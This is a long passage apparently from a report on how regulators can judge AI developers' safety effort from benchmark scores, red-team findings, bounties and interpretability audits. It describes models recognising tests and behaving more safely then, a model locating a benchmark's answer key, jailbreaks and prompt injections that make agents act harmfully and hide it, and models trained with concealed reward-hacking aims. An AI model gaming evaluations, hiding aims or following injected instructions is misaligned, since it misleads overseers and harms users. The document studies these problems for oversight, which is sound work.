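The exceptions depend on an exact coincidence. In *The Generalized Informativeness Principle* (2014), Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb construct one with two equally tempting shortcuts. Paying more after one reading of the signal deters the first shortcut but makes the second more attractive by the same amount, so the best contract ignores the signal. If the shortcuts differed even slightly, the signal would be useful again.

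Developers are most tempted to take large shortcuts when safety work brings little benefit until it is nearly finished. If a half-built monitoring system catches almost no misuse, a developer has little reason to build half of one, so it chooses between finishing the system and never starting. A regulator should therefore list the ways a developer could save money on safety, starting with the most tempting, and look for evidence that would reveal each.

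### Judging harm instead of effort

Bonham and Riggs-Cragun disagree more fundamentally with the informativeness principle. They argue that pay should depend on the outcomes the principal values, even if those outcomes reveal little about effort.

The disagreement comes from how much control they give the agent. In Holmstrom's 1979 model, the agent chooses a level of effort, and this fixes the probabilities of all the results. In Bonham and Riggs-Cragun's, the agent can adjust the probability of every result separately. The cost grows as those probabilities move away from what they would be with minimum effort. The best contract then satisfies

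1/u′(w) = k + B(x) − w

where w is pay, B(x) is the value of outcome x to the principal, and k is a constant. The likelihood score has disappeared. An agent with this much control responds to a penalty on one outcome by making that particular outcome rarer, so each penalty should reflect how much the principal wants to avoid the outcome. Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes, in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems*, likewise find that informativeness plays no role when the agent can choose any distribution of output.

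If the principal can't observe x, Bonham and Riggs-Cragun replace B(x) with its expected value given the available evidence. Evaluation scores and safety logs could then count, but only as predictors of harm. Suppose a more capable model is safer even though its developer did no extra safety work. A regulator judging effort would subtract the effect of capability from the model's safety score, while one judging outcomes would credit the developer with the full score.

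The outcome approach suits harms that are common, easy to trace and small enough for the developer to pay for. If an AI billing system makes thousands of errors a year, a buyer can charge the developer for the cost of each error without knowing how hard anyone worked to prevent it.

The approach is less suitable for catastrophes, because penalties can't rise with harm above 100 if the developer has only 100, and no developer can finely adjust the odds of an accident it has never seen. Relying on predicted harm is also a problem when developers tune to a test. In Bonham and Riggs-Cragun's model, rewarding a piece of evidence doesn't change how much harm to expect at each level of that evidence, but tuning does. In the earlier example, a score of 10 went with safety of 10 before the regulator paid for scores, and a score of 36 went with no safety afterwards.

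### What real contracts do

The evidence that companies follow the informativeness principle is mixed. Companies that did would generally remove measurable luck from their chief executives' pay. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested this in 2001, using changes in the oil price among other things. They treated a company's performance as the sum of the executive's actions, observable luck and noise, estimated how much of it came from luck, and tested whether pay changed with that part. They found that it did, and suggested that executives were influencing their own pay.

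Later researchers reported that executives gain more from good luck than they lose from bad luck. Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, checked this with data from 1992 to 2014. They counted at least 17 choices that such a study requires and tried more than 200 combinations. Fewer than 3% of the results showed a statistically significant asymmetry of the kind reported earlier. They could reproduce the earlier finding, but it disappeared after small changes to the method. Their result concerns only the asymmetry, so executives may still gain from good luck and lose equally from bad.

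Paying for luck isn't necessarily a mistake. In their paper on limited liability, Chaigneau and colleagues note that studies of paying for luck typically look at very good or very bad results, such as those caused by spikes and troughs in the oil price. At those extremes, pay may be unable to respond to another signal. In *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* (2017), Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb give the same explanation for why executives' contracts seldom depend on the outcome of lawsuits against the company. An executive whose company is in such serious legal trouble has usually lost the job already. Bonham and Riggs-Cragun's theory offers another explanation for paying for luck, which is that shareholders value profits wherever they come from.

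Companies don't consistently give noisy measures less weight either. Bonham and Riggs-Cragun cite a 2003 study by Core, Guay and Verrecchia, who found that noisier measures had less weight in chief executives' cash pay but more in their total pay.

A bank's bonus scheme shows what can happen when supervisors choose the weights. Ittner, Larcker and Meyer (2003) studied the scheme over several years. It used a scorecard of financial and non-financial measures. According to a summary by the accounting scholar Martin, supervisors could ignore measures on the scorecard, add others and change the criteria from one period to the next. They gave more weight to financial measures, and they did not favour the non-financial measures that better predicted financial results. Employees complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard.

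Shifting criteria weaken incentives, and they would weaken an AI developer's incentives if its regulator kept changing the weights on evaluations, logs and incident reports. But evidence from one bank is limited, and discretion can be useful when a supervisor suspects that someone has manipulated a score.

Publishing the weight given to each piece of evidence will not help much if the developer thinks the evidence is unrelated to its work. *Equilibrium contracts and boundedly rational expectations*, by Schumacher and Thysen, models an agent that may misunderstand how its actions affect results. The best contract in that model uses an extra signal only if the agent believes the signal reflects its actions. A developer that regards audit findings as random will not work harder to improve them, even if the regulator has good evidence that they depend on effort.

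## Evaluation scores

Evaluation scores are the easiest kind of evidence to compare, because a regulator can set one developer's number beside another's. In the earlier invented example, differences in capability made up most of the noise in the score. Those differences are only one of several sources of noise that researchers have measured in real scores.

### Safety scores that follow capability

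Researchers call the effect of general capability on a safety score "capability confounding". In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common it was. They first calculated a single number for each model's general capability, in three steps.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense.
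2. They rescaled the results of each test to have an average of zero and a variance of 1, so that no test would dominate because of its units.
3. They found the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differed most. Statisticians call this the first principal component. It captured 70.8% of the variance, and each model's value on it became its capability score.

They then compared the ranking of the models by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Every benchmark is scored so that a higher number means a safer model.

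| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attack prompts that people wrote | −31.4% |
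| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated with capability. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and MT-Bench, then a common measure of alignment with human preferences, had a higher correlation with capability than that.

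Squaring a correlation gives a rough idea of how much a regulator would gain by knowing the model's capability. By this measure, capability is associated with about 62% of the variation in rank for MT-Bench. If safety effort doesn't affect capability, removing that share would multiply the information score by about 2.6, compared with 16 in the invented example.

A strongly negative correlation with capability is a problem too. Ren and colleagues consider the weapons benchmark hard to misuse because a developer can't raise its score just by making the model stronger. But a developer with a weak model gets a good score without doing any safety work, so a regulator has as much reason to adjust for capability on this benchmark as on MT-Bench.

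These correlations may partly reflect effort, since the developers of the strongest models may also do the most safety work. If so, a regulator that removed everything linked to capability would lose some evidence of that effort.

### Benchmarks that disagree

The models in that study are now old, but the pattern has lasted. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other benchmarks for the same concept.

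The study mainly tested whether benchmarks that supposedly measure the same thing rank models alike. It excluded four benchmarks on which models barely differed and four with formatting problems, leaving 48. Capability benchmarks for the same concept mostly agreed. But correlations were often close to zero or negative among benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, among those for bias, and among those for detecting unsafe content.

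Similarity in how two benchmarks collect and grade answers was a better predictor of whether they ranked models alike than similarity in subject. Two benchmarks that both use a language model to grade answers tend to rank models alike, even if only one of them tests refusal.

Desai and colleagues also examined BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new commercial model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy score correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

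Good benchmarks can still agree only weakly. Desai and colleagues note that a safety concept can have many sides, and a developer could work hard on one and neglect another. The problem is that the developer can choose which result to publish. If five bias benchmarks ranked models independently of one another, a model no better than the rest would have a 67% chance of reaching the top fifth on at least one.

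Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found similar disagreement among tests of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. On R-Judge, which asks a model to judge records of other agents' behaviour, it was the worst at recognising harmless records and wrongly flagged 96% of them as harmful. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can gain points by being incompetent.

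R-Judge has a further weakness in its scoring rule. The rule, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two proportions: the share of unsafe records that the model catches, and the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so the first proportion is 1. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, the second is 0.527. The program's score is therefore

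F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than a program that labels every record unsafe, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labelled 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702. A developer could quickly get most of that score by making its model label every record unsafe. Wang and colleagues point out that such a model would score only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records.

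### Why a low correlation with capability is not enough

A regulator might respond by using only benchmarks that have little to do with capability. One candidate is *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), which tests what a model does when it has the means to cause harm. The model gets a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful, and is explicitly warned against using the harmful one. The safe tool keeps returning errors while the scenario adds pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. The score is based on how often the model uses the harmful tool. *PropensityBench* reports that this tendency is "largely decoupled" from general capability.

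Eliminating a score's correlation with capability removes one source of noise, but the score still might not respond to safety work. A coin toss is uncorrelated with capability, yet its information score is zero because safety work doesn't change how the coin lands. Ren and colleagues likewise warn that a low correlation is little evidence of a benchmark's quality.

PropensityBench scores can also change for reasons unrelated to effort or capability. When Sehwag and colleagues gave harmful tools innocent-sounding names, OpenAI's o4-mini chose them 59.3% of the time instead of 15.8%, even though the tools' functions and warnings were unchanged. This shows a weakness in the model's safety training, but it also means two evaluators could get very different scores from the same model by naming the tools differently.

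### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make it behave differently in tests than in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 746 transcripts. Given one random transcript of each kind, the models would pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did best within their own family.

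Those models were answering a direct question, so the result measures an ability that they might not use unprompted. One sign that a model does use it unprompted is a remark in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety report that accompanies the model, that the rate of such remarks is "significantly higher than in prior models". In October 2025 the company withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. It explained that the model had often recognised the scenarios and that it did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

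Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Anthropic looked inside its models for signs of this recognition. Anthropic found such signs in about 26% of the problems in a well-known coding test and in under 1% of real conversations.

The newest figures, from November 2026, come from *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), which gave six models eleven tasks in which following an innocent instruction would cause harm, such as putting a Salmonella culture into a fridge meant for chemicals. Some versions asked for a single answer, and others had the model control a robot step by step. Where Alt could see the models' reasoning, it showed suspicion of a test in 19% of single-answer episodes and 6% of step-by-step ones.

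One of the six, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of episodes when it suspected a test and 39% when it didn't. Suspicion may not explain the whole gap, because the single-answer versions aroused more suspicion and also led to fewer unsafe actions across the six models. The models acted unsafely in 14% of episodes when they answered questions in chat and 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. The three models with downloadable weights accounted for the increase. A chat score for one of those three would have been a poor guide to its safety in a robot, whether or not it suspected a test.

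*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) reports a larger gap in Qwen3-32B, an openly available Chinese model. The model refused harmful requests 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it mentioned a possible test of the model's abilities, and 79.8% when it mentioned a possible safety test. These are correlations from 55 requests chosen because they often raised suspicion of a test, and an obviously dangerous request might cause both the suspicion and the refusal.

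*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that is better evidence of cause, though its results are harder to interpret. Across 35 open models, average compliance with harmful requests was 18.0%. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response cut it to 13.2%, but telling them that the situation was real cut it to 12.2%. Perhaps the models become more careful whenever something seems to be at stake. Nayan and colleagues conclude that no single awareness score reliably predicts safety in use.

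Whether a model recognises that it is being tested affects which results help a regulator judge its developer's effort. Suppose a careful developer's model acts unsafely in 1% of cases and a careless developer's in 5%, and the regulator runs 100 independent test cases. The table shows the likelihood ratios if neither model recognises the test, and if both recognise 90% of the cases and behave safely in those.

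| | No failures in 100 cases | At least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model recognises the test | 62 | 0.64 |
| Both recognise 90% of cases | 1.5 | 0.24 |

If a model doesn't recognise that it is being tested, a clean result is strong evidence that its developer was careful, and a failure is weak evidence of carelessness. If it does recognise tests, the 100 cases provide about as much information as ten, so a clean result is only weak evidence of care. A failure becomes stronger evidence of carelessness, because the careful developer's model then rarely fails. A regulator that suspects a model recognises tests should therefore give more weight to bad scores than to good ones.

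Awareness can also be a form of capability confounding. If newer models are better at spotting tests and behave better when they do, scores will rise from one generation to the next without extra safety work. Safety work can also make it harder to tell why scores improved. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research in which training against covert behaviour reduced that behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, which may explain some of the improvement.

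### Getting more information from a score

Adjusting for capability is a sensible first step. A regulator can plot safety scores against capability for many models and judge each model by how far it sits above or below the trend. Suppose one developer's model scores 80 when models of similar capability average 82, and another's scores 75 when models of its capability average 68. The second model has the lower score, but it is 7 points above the average for its capability, while the first is 2 points below.

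The adjustment depends on how accurately capability is measured. Wang and colleagues used two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and warn that these leave out tool use and planning. Comparing the same model before and after safety work would avoid this problem, unless the developer supplied a deliberately poor "before" version.

Some scoring rules need less adjustment than others. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with the accuracy of language models, because it also rewards correct answers. Root-mean-square calibration error, which measures only the mismatch, had a correlation of 20.1%.

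The regulator should also use tests that neither the developer nor the model has seen. This limits how far a developer can tune a model to the test and stops the model from looking up the answers. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was taking BrowseComp, a web-research test, then found the answer key and used it.

New questions can still look like test questions, so they should resemble ordinary work. In early versions of SayDo, models often suspected a test if they met a hazard immediately, so Alt put one or two harmless tasks before each hazard. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of test awareness beside every safety score.

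Vishwarupe and colleagues go further and propose running the same tasks in both test-like and realistic settings and reporting the two results separately. They prove that an average over both settings can't reveal the gap between them. A model that is always safe in tests and never safe in use averages one half, as does one that is safe half the time in both.

When outsiders run the tests, they make many of the choices the developer would otherwise make, including the benchmark, the scoring rule and the names of the tools. They should make these choices before they see any results. But a model can recognise an outsider's test too, and outsiders seldom know what a developer's real traffic looks like. Li and colleagues had to assemble their examples of real use from public sources, and they say these examples are unlikely to match any one company's traffic.

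Finally, every score needs error bars. If two models each pass about 90% of 100 independent test items, each score has a standard error of 3 points, and the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 4.2 points. A gap of less than about 8 points could therefore easily be due to chance. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take nearly 280 items per model.

Correlations across small groups of models can mislead. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm scores and recognising harmless records on R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Error bars from this kind of resampling cover only chance variation, so a score that mostly measures capability can still have very narrow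 ones.

### Do scores rise with safety spending?

None of the studies cited here measured how much money, staff or computing power a developer put into safety. A regulator therefore can't use them to estimate how many points a score gains from more effort, and the 2 points per unit in the earlier example remains an assumption.

The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared models from different developers and adjusted for capability. The developer still accounted for roughly 34% of the variation in how well models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 57% of the variation in how well they resisted jailbreaks. These differences between developers could come from safety work, but they could also come from the choice of training data, a commercial decision about how often to refuse, or a skill that the capability tests missed.

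Paying testers to do different amounts of safety work on copies of one model, as suggested earlier, would distinguish between these explanations. A regulator with access to audited safety budgets could also check whether scores rise with spending across developers, but the error bars would be wide because there are so few frontier developers.

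## Red-team findings

Red-teamers can choose each attack based on how the last one went, so they find faults that a fixed set of questions would miss. The number of faults they find depends partly on their skill, how long they search and how much of the system they can see, so a regulator can't assume that a developer with fewer reported faults was more careful.

### Why a count of flaws is a poor signal

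In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable attacks that defeat a model's safeguards across a whole class of harmful requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the requests in any one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking. FAR.AI tried 1,000 attacks that a program assembled at random and 500 that one experienced red-teamer designed from the same techniques. The last column of the table gives FAR.AI's estimate of what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search.

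| Model | Found by 1,000 random attacks | Found by 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Grok did worse than Gemini in both searches. But a regulator who had the expert's count for Gemini and the random count for Grok would see 231 flaws for Gemini and 63 for Grok, and would conclude that Gemini did worse.

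Red-team findings also depend on how much access the developer gives testers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, use prototypes of its safeguards and read the reasoning of its safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The institute sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities, some of which an ordinary attacker would have struggled to find. If OpenAI had refused this access, it would probably have known of fewer flaws.

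When a developer's own staff search for faults, a long list of findings can be a sign of high effort. Forty people who attack a model for a year will find more faults than four people who test it for a week. The likelihood ratio of a high count can therefore be above or below 1, depending on who searched.

### The cost of the first serious flaw

A better signal is how much time or money a competent attacker needs to find the first serious flaw. Defensive work increases this amount, because blocking an easy attack forces the attacker to look for a harder one. The amount also doesn't depend on how long testers keep testing after they find that first flaw.

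The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the older model's safeguards against biological misuse, using an attack that was already public. Defeating the newer model's safeguards took over 7 hours and a new attack. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and only the difficulty of finding one has varied. The fact that experts can break a model has therefore so far revealed nothing about its developer's effort.

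The institute attributes the differences between models mainly to how much effort and money each company has put into its defences. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the institute's red team took about 5 hours to break one model on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Because both times are for the same model, general capability can't easily explain the gap. Targeted defensive work can, though perhaps not all of it, since a topic with few innocent uses is easier to defend. Neither Davies nor the institute compared hours with audited safety budgets, so nobody can yet say how much longer a model would take to break if its developer spent another million dollars on defences.

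A single measurement of this kind is also very noisy. If testers find flaws at random but at a steady average rate, the time to the first one follows an exponential distribution. Even if two models are equally hard to break, finding the first flaw would take at least three times as long in the second model as in the first in one comparison out of four, and at least 40 times as long in about one out of 41. The institute's 40-fold gap is therefore unlikely to be luck, unless it picked that pair from many, but a threefold gap could easily be luck.

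FAR.AI's dollar figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are more reliable for comparing models than as prices. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the $14,000 as a lower limit and says that it certifies nothing. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, up to about 0.3% of all such attacks might still work. FAR.AI's techniques combine in more than 100 million ways, so the search could have missed some 300,000 universal jailbreaks. Other people have broken one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

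A low cost of breaking a model is stronger evidence about its developer than a high cost. FAR.AI tested only attacks that developers can block with publicly described defences, which some developers already use in their products. If a model can be broken for $58, its developer has probably not done work that its competitors have. But a developer may pass the test either by doing a great deal of work or by copying the minimum.

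### Robustness and capability

The number of hours experts need to break a model would be a much worse signal if stronger models were harder to break without any extra safety work. The best way to check this is through public competitions, in which hundreds of people attack many models for prizes.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models for $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 of their roughly 1.8 million attempts succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute compared each model's resistance to a selection of these attacks with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance, compared with about 62% of the variation in scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following that was once a common measure of alignment with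 human preferences. Capability therefore seems to confound the results of these attacks much less than it confounds MT-Bench scores.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition that tested whether instructions hidden in emails, files or web pages could make an AI agent do something harmful and conceal it from the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

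Attackers succeeded slightly less often against more capable models, but the correlation of −0.31 was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.3, so a fairly strong link remains possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same GPQA score, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, attackers succeeded less often against the larger models. This may be because those models were more capable, or because Anthropic did more safety work on its most expensive model.

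For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. This is a good argument for using a success rate rather than a count, because stopping the competition halfway would have roughly halved the count but barely changed the rate.

The results still depended heavily on a few skilled people, and they also depended on other developers' models. The 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. An expert who breaks the strongest model can therefore make its competitors easier to break, even though their developers have changed nothing.

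The company Gray Swan now runs these competitions every few months. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five rounds between January and August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that attacks saved from two of those rounds had an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro was for a single attempt. OpenAI also found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol.

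Improvements like these are probably due in part to the choice of attacks. Attacks are saved in a collection because they beat an earlier model, so a new model starts with an advantage. Fresh attackers are a fairer test because they can adapt to the new model.

### Three flaws in 30 hours or six in 300

Suppose equally skilled testers, with the same access, find 3 serious flaws in developer A's model in 30 hours and 6 in developer B's model in 300 hours. B's model has twice as many known flaws but looks five times as hard to break.

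| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 3 | 6 |
| Hours of searching | 30 | 300 |
| Flaws per 100 hours | 10 | 2 |
| Average hours per flaw | 10 | 50 |
| 95% range for hours per flaw | 3 to 48 | 23 to 136 |

The ranges treat flaws as independent events that occur at a constant rate. The ranges overlap, but comparing the two rates directly is more informative. The logarithm of their ratio has a standard error of about √(1/3 + 1/6), or 0.71, which gives a rough 95% range of 1.25 to 20 for the ratio. If the models were equally hard to break, the 30-hour search would find three or more of the nine flaws only about 4% of the time.

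B's model is therefore probably harder to break, but the regulator can't tell by how much. The regulator could reasonably inspect A more closely on this evidence, but fining A five times as much would be rash.

The precision of the estimate depends on how many flaws the testers find. To halve the margin of error for B, they would need to find about 24 flaws, which would take around 1,200 hours. Strong safeguards are expensive to measure because their flaws take longer to find, so a regulator with a small budget will learn more about which models are weak than about which of two strong models is better.

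If the regulator sets the number of red-teaming hours, the hours contain no information about the developer's effort. But the number of findings is hard to interpret without knowing the hours, just as an evaluation score is hard to interpret without knowing the model's capability.

### What a bounty reveals

A developer can also offer a reward for finding a flaw. Developments Today's *A bug bounty aimed at biology risk* describes a bounty that OpenAI opened in April 2026. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.5 answer all five of its biology safety questions.

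If someone claims a bounty quickly, the flaw was probably easy to find. An unclaimed bounty is harder to interpret. A researcher who expects a one-in-ten chance of winning $25,000 should spend no more than $2,500 worth of time on it, so the offer may attract much less searching than one would expect from a $25,000 prize, or none at all. A regulator would need to know how many people took part, how skilled they were and how long they spent.

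The developer could raise the reward in steps until someone claimed it, which would give a rough market price for breaking the model. If several developers offered rewards together under one set of rules, their prices would be easier to compare. As a start, Reflection, which makes the Beam model, and other laboratories are sponsoring a three-week public bounty on AI agents, as *Beam Model Technical Report* notes.

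### Speed of repair

The cost of finding a flaw depends mostly on work the developer did before the test. Repair time depends more on what the developer keeps in place afterwards, such as staff who read reports and engineers who can change the safeguards quickly. A developer can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so repair time adds information even for a regulator that already knows the cost.

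In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a way to take over the computer that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was using. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

Repair time also affects how much harm a flaw can do. Suppose outsiders report six serious flaws a year to each of two developers. If the first repairs each flaw in a day, its users face a known flaw for 6 days a year. If the second takes 30 days per flaw, its users face a known flaw for up to 180 days.

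A developer can quickly block a reported attack without stopping similar ones. After researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls that led to a temporary worldwide shutdown of the model. CybersecAsia reports that Anthropic restored it with a new filter, which the company says blocks that attack more than 99% of the time. This figure doesn't show how well the filter handles similar attacks. Timm and colleagues adapted published attacks instead of copying them, because developers often block the exact version that has circulated. A regulator should therefore count a flaw as repaired only when close variants of the attack also fail. Its measure of repair time should exclude days when the model was offline, because nobody could exploit the flaw then.

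Repair time has to be measured from when the developer receives a report, and AI Frontiers argues that outside researchers need better ways to send reports. A developer with no working channel might have a short average repair time because it hears about few flaws. Government testers may also get a faster response than an unknown researcher would. A regulator could check by sending some of its reports anonymously through the public channel.

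### Ways to make a model look harder to break

The developer often decides what counts as a failure. OpenAI's bounty covered only biology, in one version of one product, and excluded other safety problems, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*. The UK institute's experts broke the same model's safeguards against hacking on every malicious request that OpenAI had given them, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 would have had this serious flaw even if nobody had claimed the biology bounty.

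Progress in one area can hide a lack of progress in others. In FAR.AI's expert search, the number of universal jailbreaks for biology fell from 10 in Grok 4.3 to none in Grok 4.5, but the numbers in the other four areas stayed about the same or rose. A regulator could choose which areas to test and announce them only when testing begins.

A developer can also make its model harder to break by having it refuse more of everything. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested this for OpenAI. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Testers should therefore measure how often a model answers harmless requests as well as how often it refuses the ones it should.

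Unpublished tests can distort the evidence a great deal. If a model takes an average of 5 hours to break, and its developer commissions five separate searches but publishes only the longest, the published time will average more than 11 hours. The regulator can prevent this by requiring developers to register each search before it starts. Even published results may not help the regulator judge a particular company. The UK institute's report, for example, doesn't name the two models in its 40-fold comparison.

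Testers who depend on the developer for their next contract may be reluctant to challenge a narrow definition of failure. Four private organisations, all with long-standing relationships with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra and found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria. Their experience with OpenAI's systems probably made them better testers, and they had access that ordinary users lack. But OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that obtained help with developing cyberattacks, and the company then added defences against them. One part of those searches used about 200,000 GPU hours. If an outsider verified that figure, it would be evidence of effort, whatever the searches found.

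Finally, attackers improve. Davies says his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. A developer could therefore do more safety work every year and still see its models break in the same number of hours. To correct for this, the regulator can ask today's testers to also attack last year's model. If that model took 10 hours to break last year and takes 2 hours now, attackers are about five times as fast, and a new model that takes 10 hours is about five times as hard to break as the old one. The testers must not use flaws that others have already found in the old model, or it will look weaker than it was.

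## Interpretability audits

Red-teamers mostly judge a model by what it does. Interpretability auditors also look for hidden knowledge and aims in the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) and sometimes in its training data.

Auditors have several tools for examining a model's activations. A probe is a small program trained to recognise a pattern in activations, such as one that accompanies a lie. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features, each with a short description. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the audited model. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone.

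*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used this last tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English. The tool's text suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with untranslated answers.

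### Finding planted flaws

Nobody knows for certain what is hidden in a real model, so researchers test auditors by planting a flaw in a model and asking them to find it. For one such test in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The model learned to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

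*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the model found its hidden aim. The successful teams could inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its training data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that the team that failed could only exchange messages with the model.

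Much of the advantage came from access to training data, although the result seems to favour looking inside models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes on this task relied crucially on that access. They gave AI agents a natural language autoencoder and no training data, and some agents still found the aim. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) puts their success rate at 12% to 15%, four to five times the rate without the tool. An earlier agent, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, succeeded in 13% of single runs and 42% of the time when researchers pooled many runs.

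For AuditBench, a broader test, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

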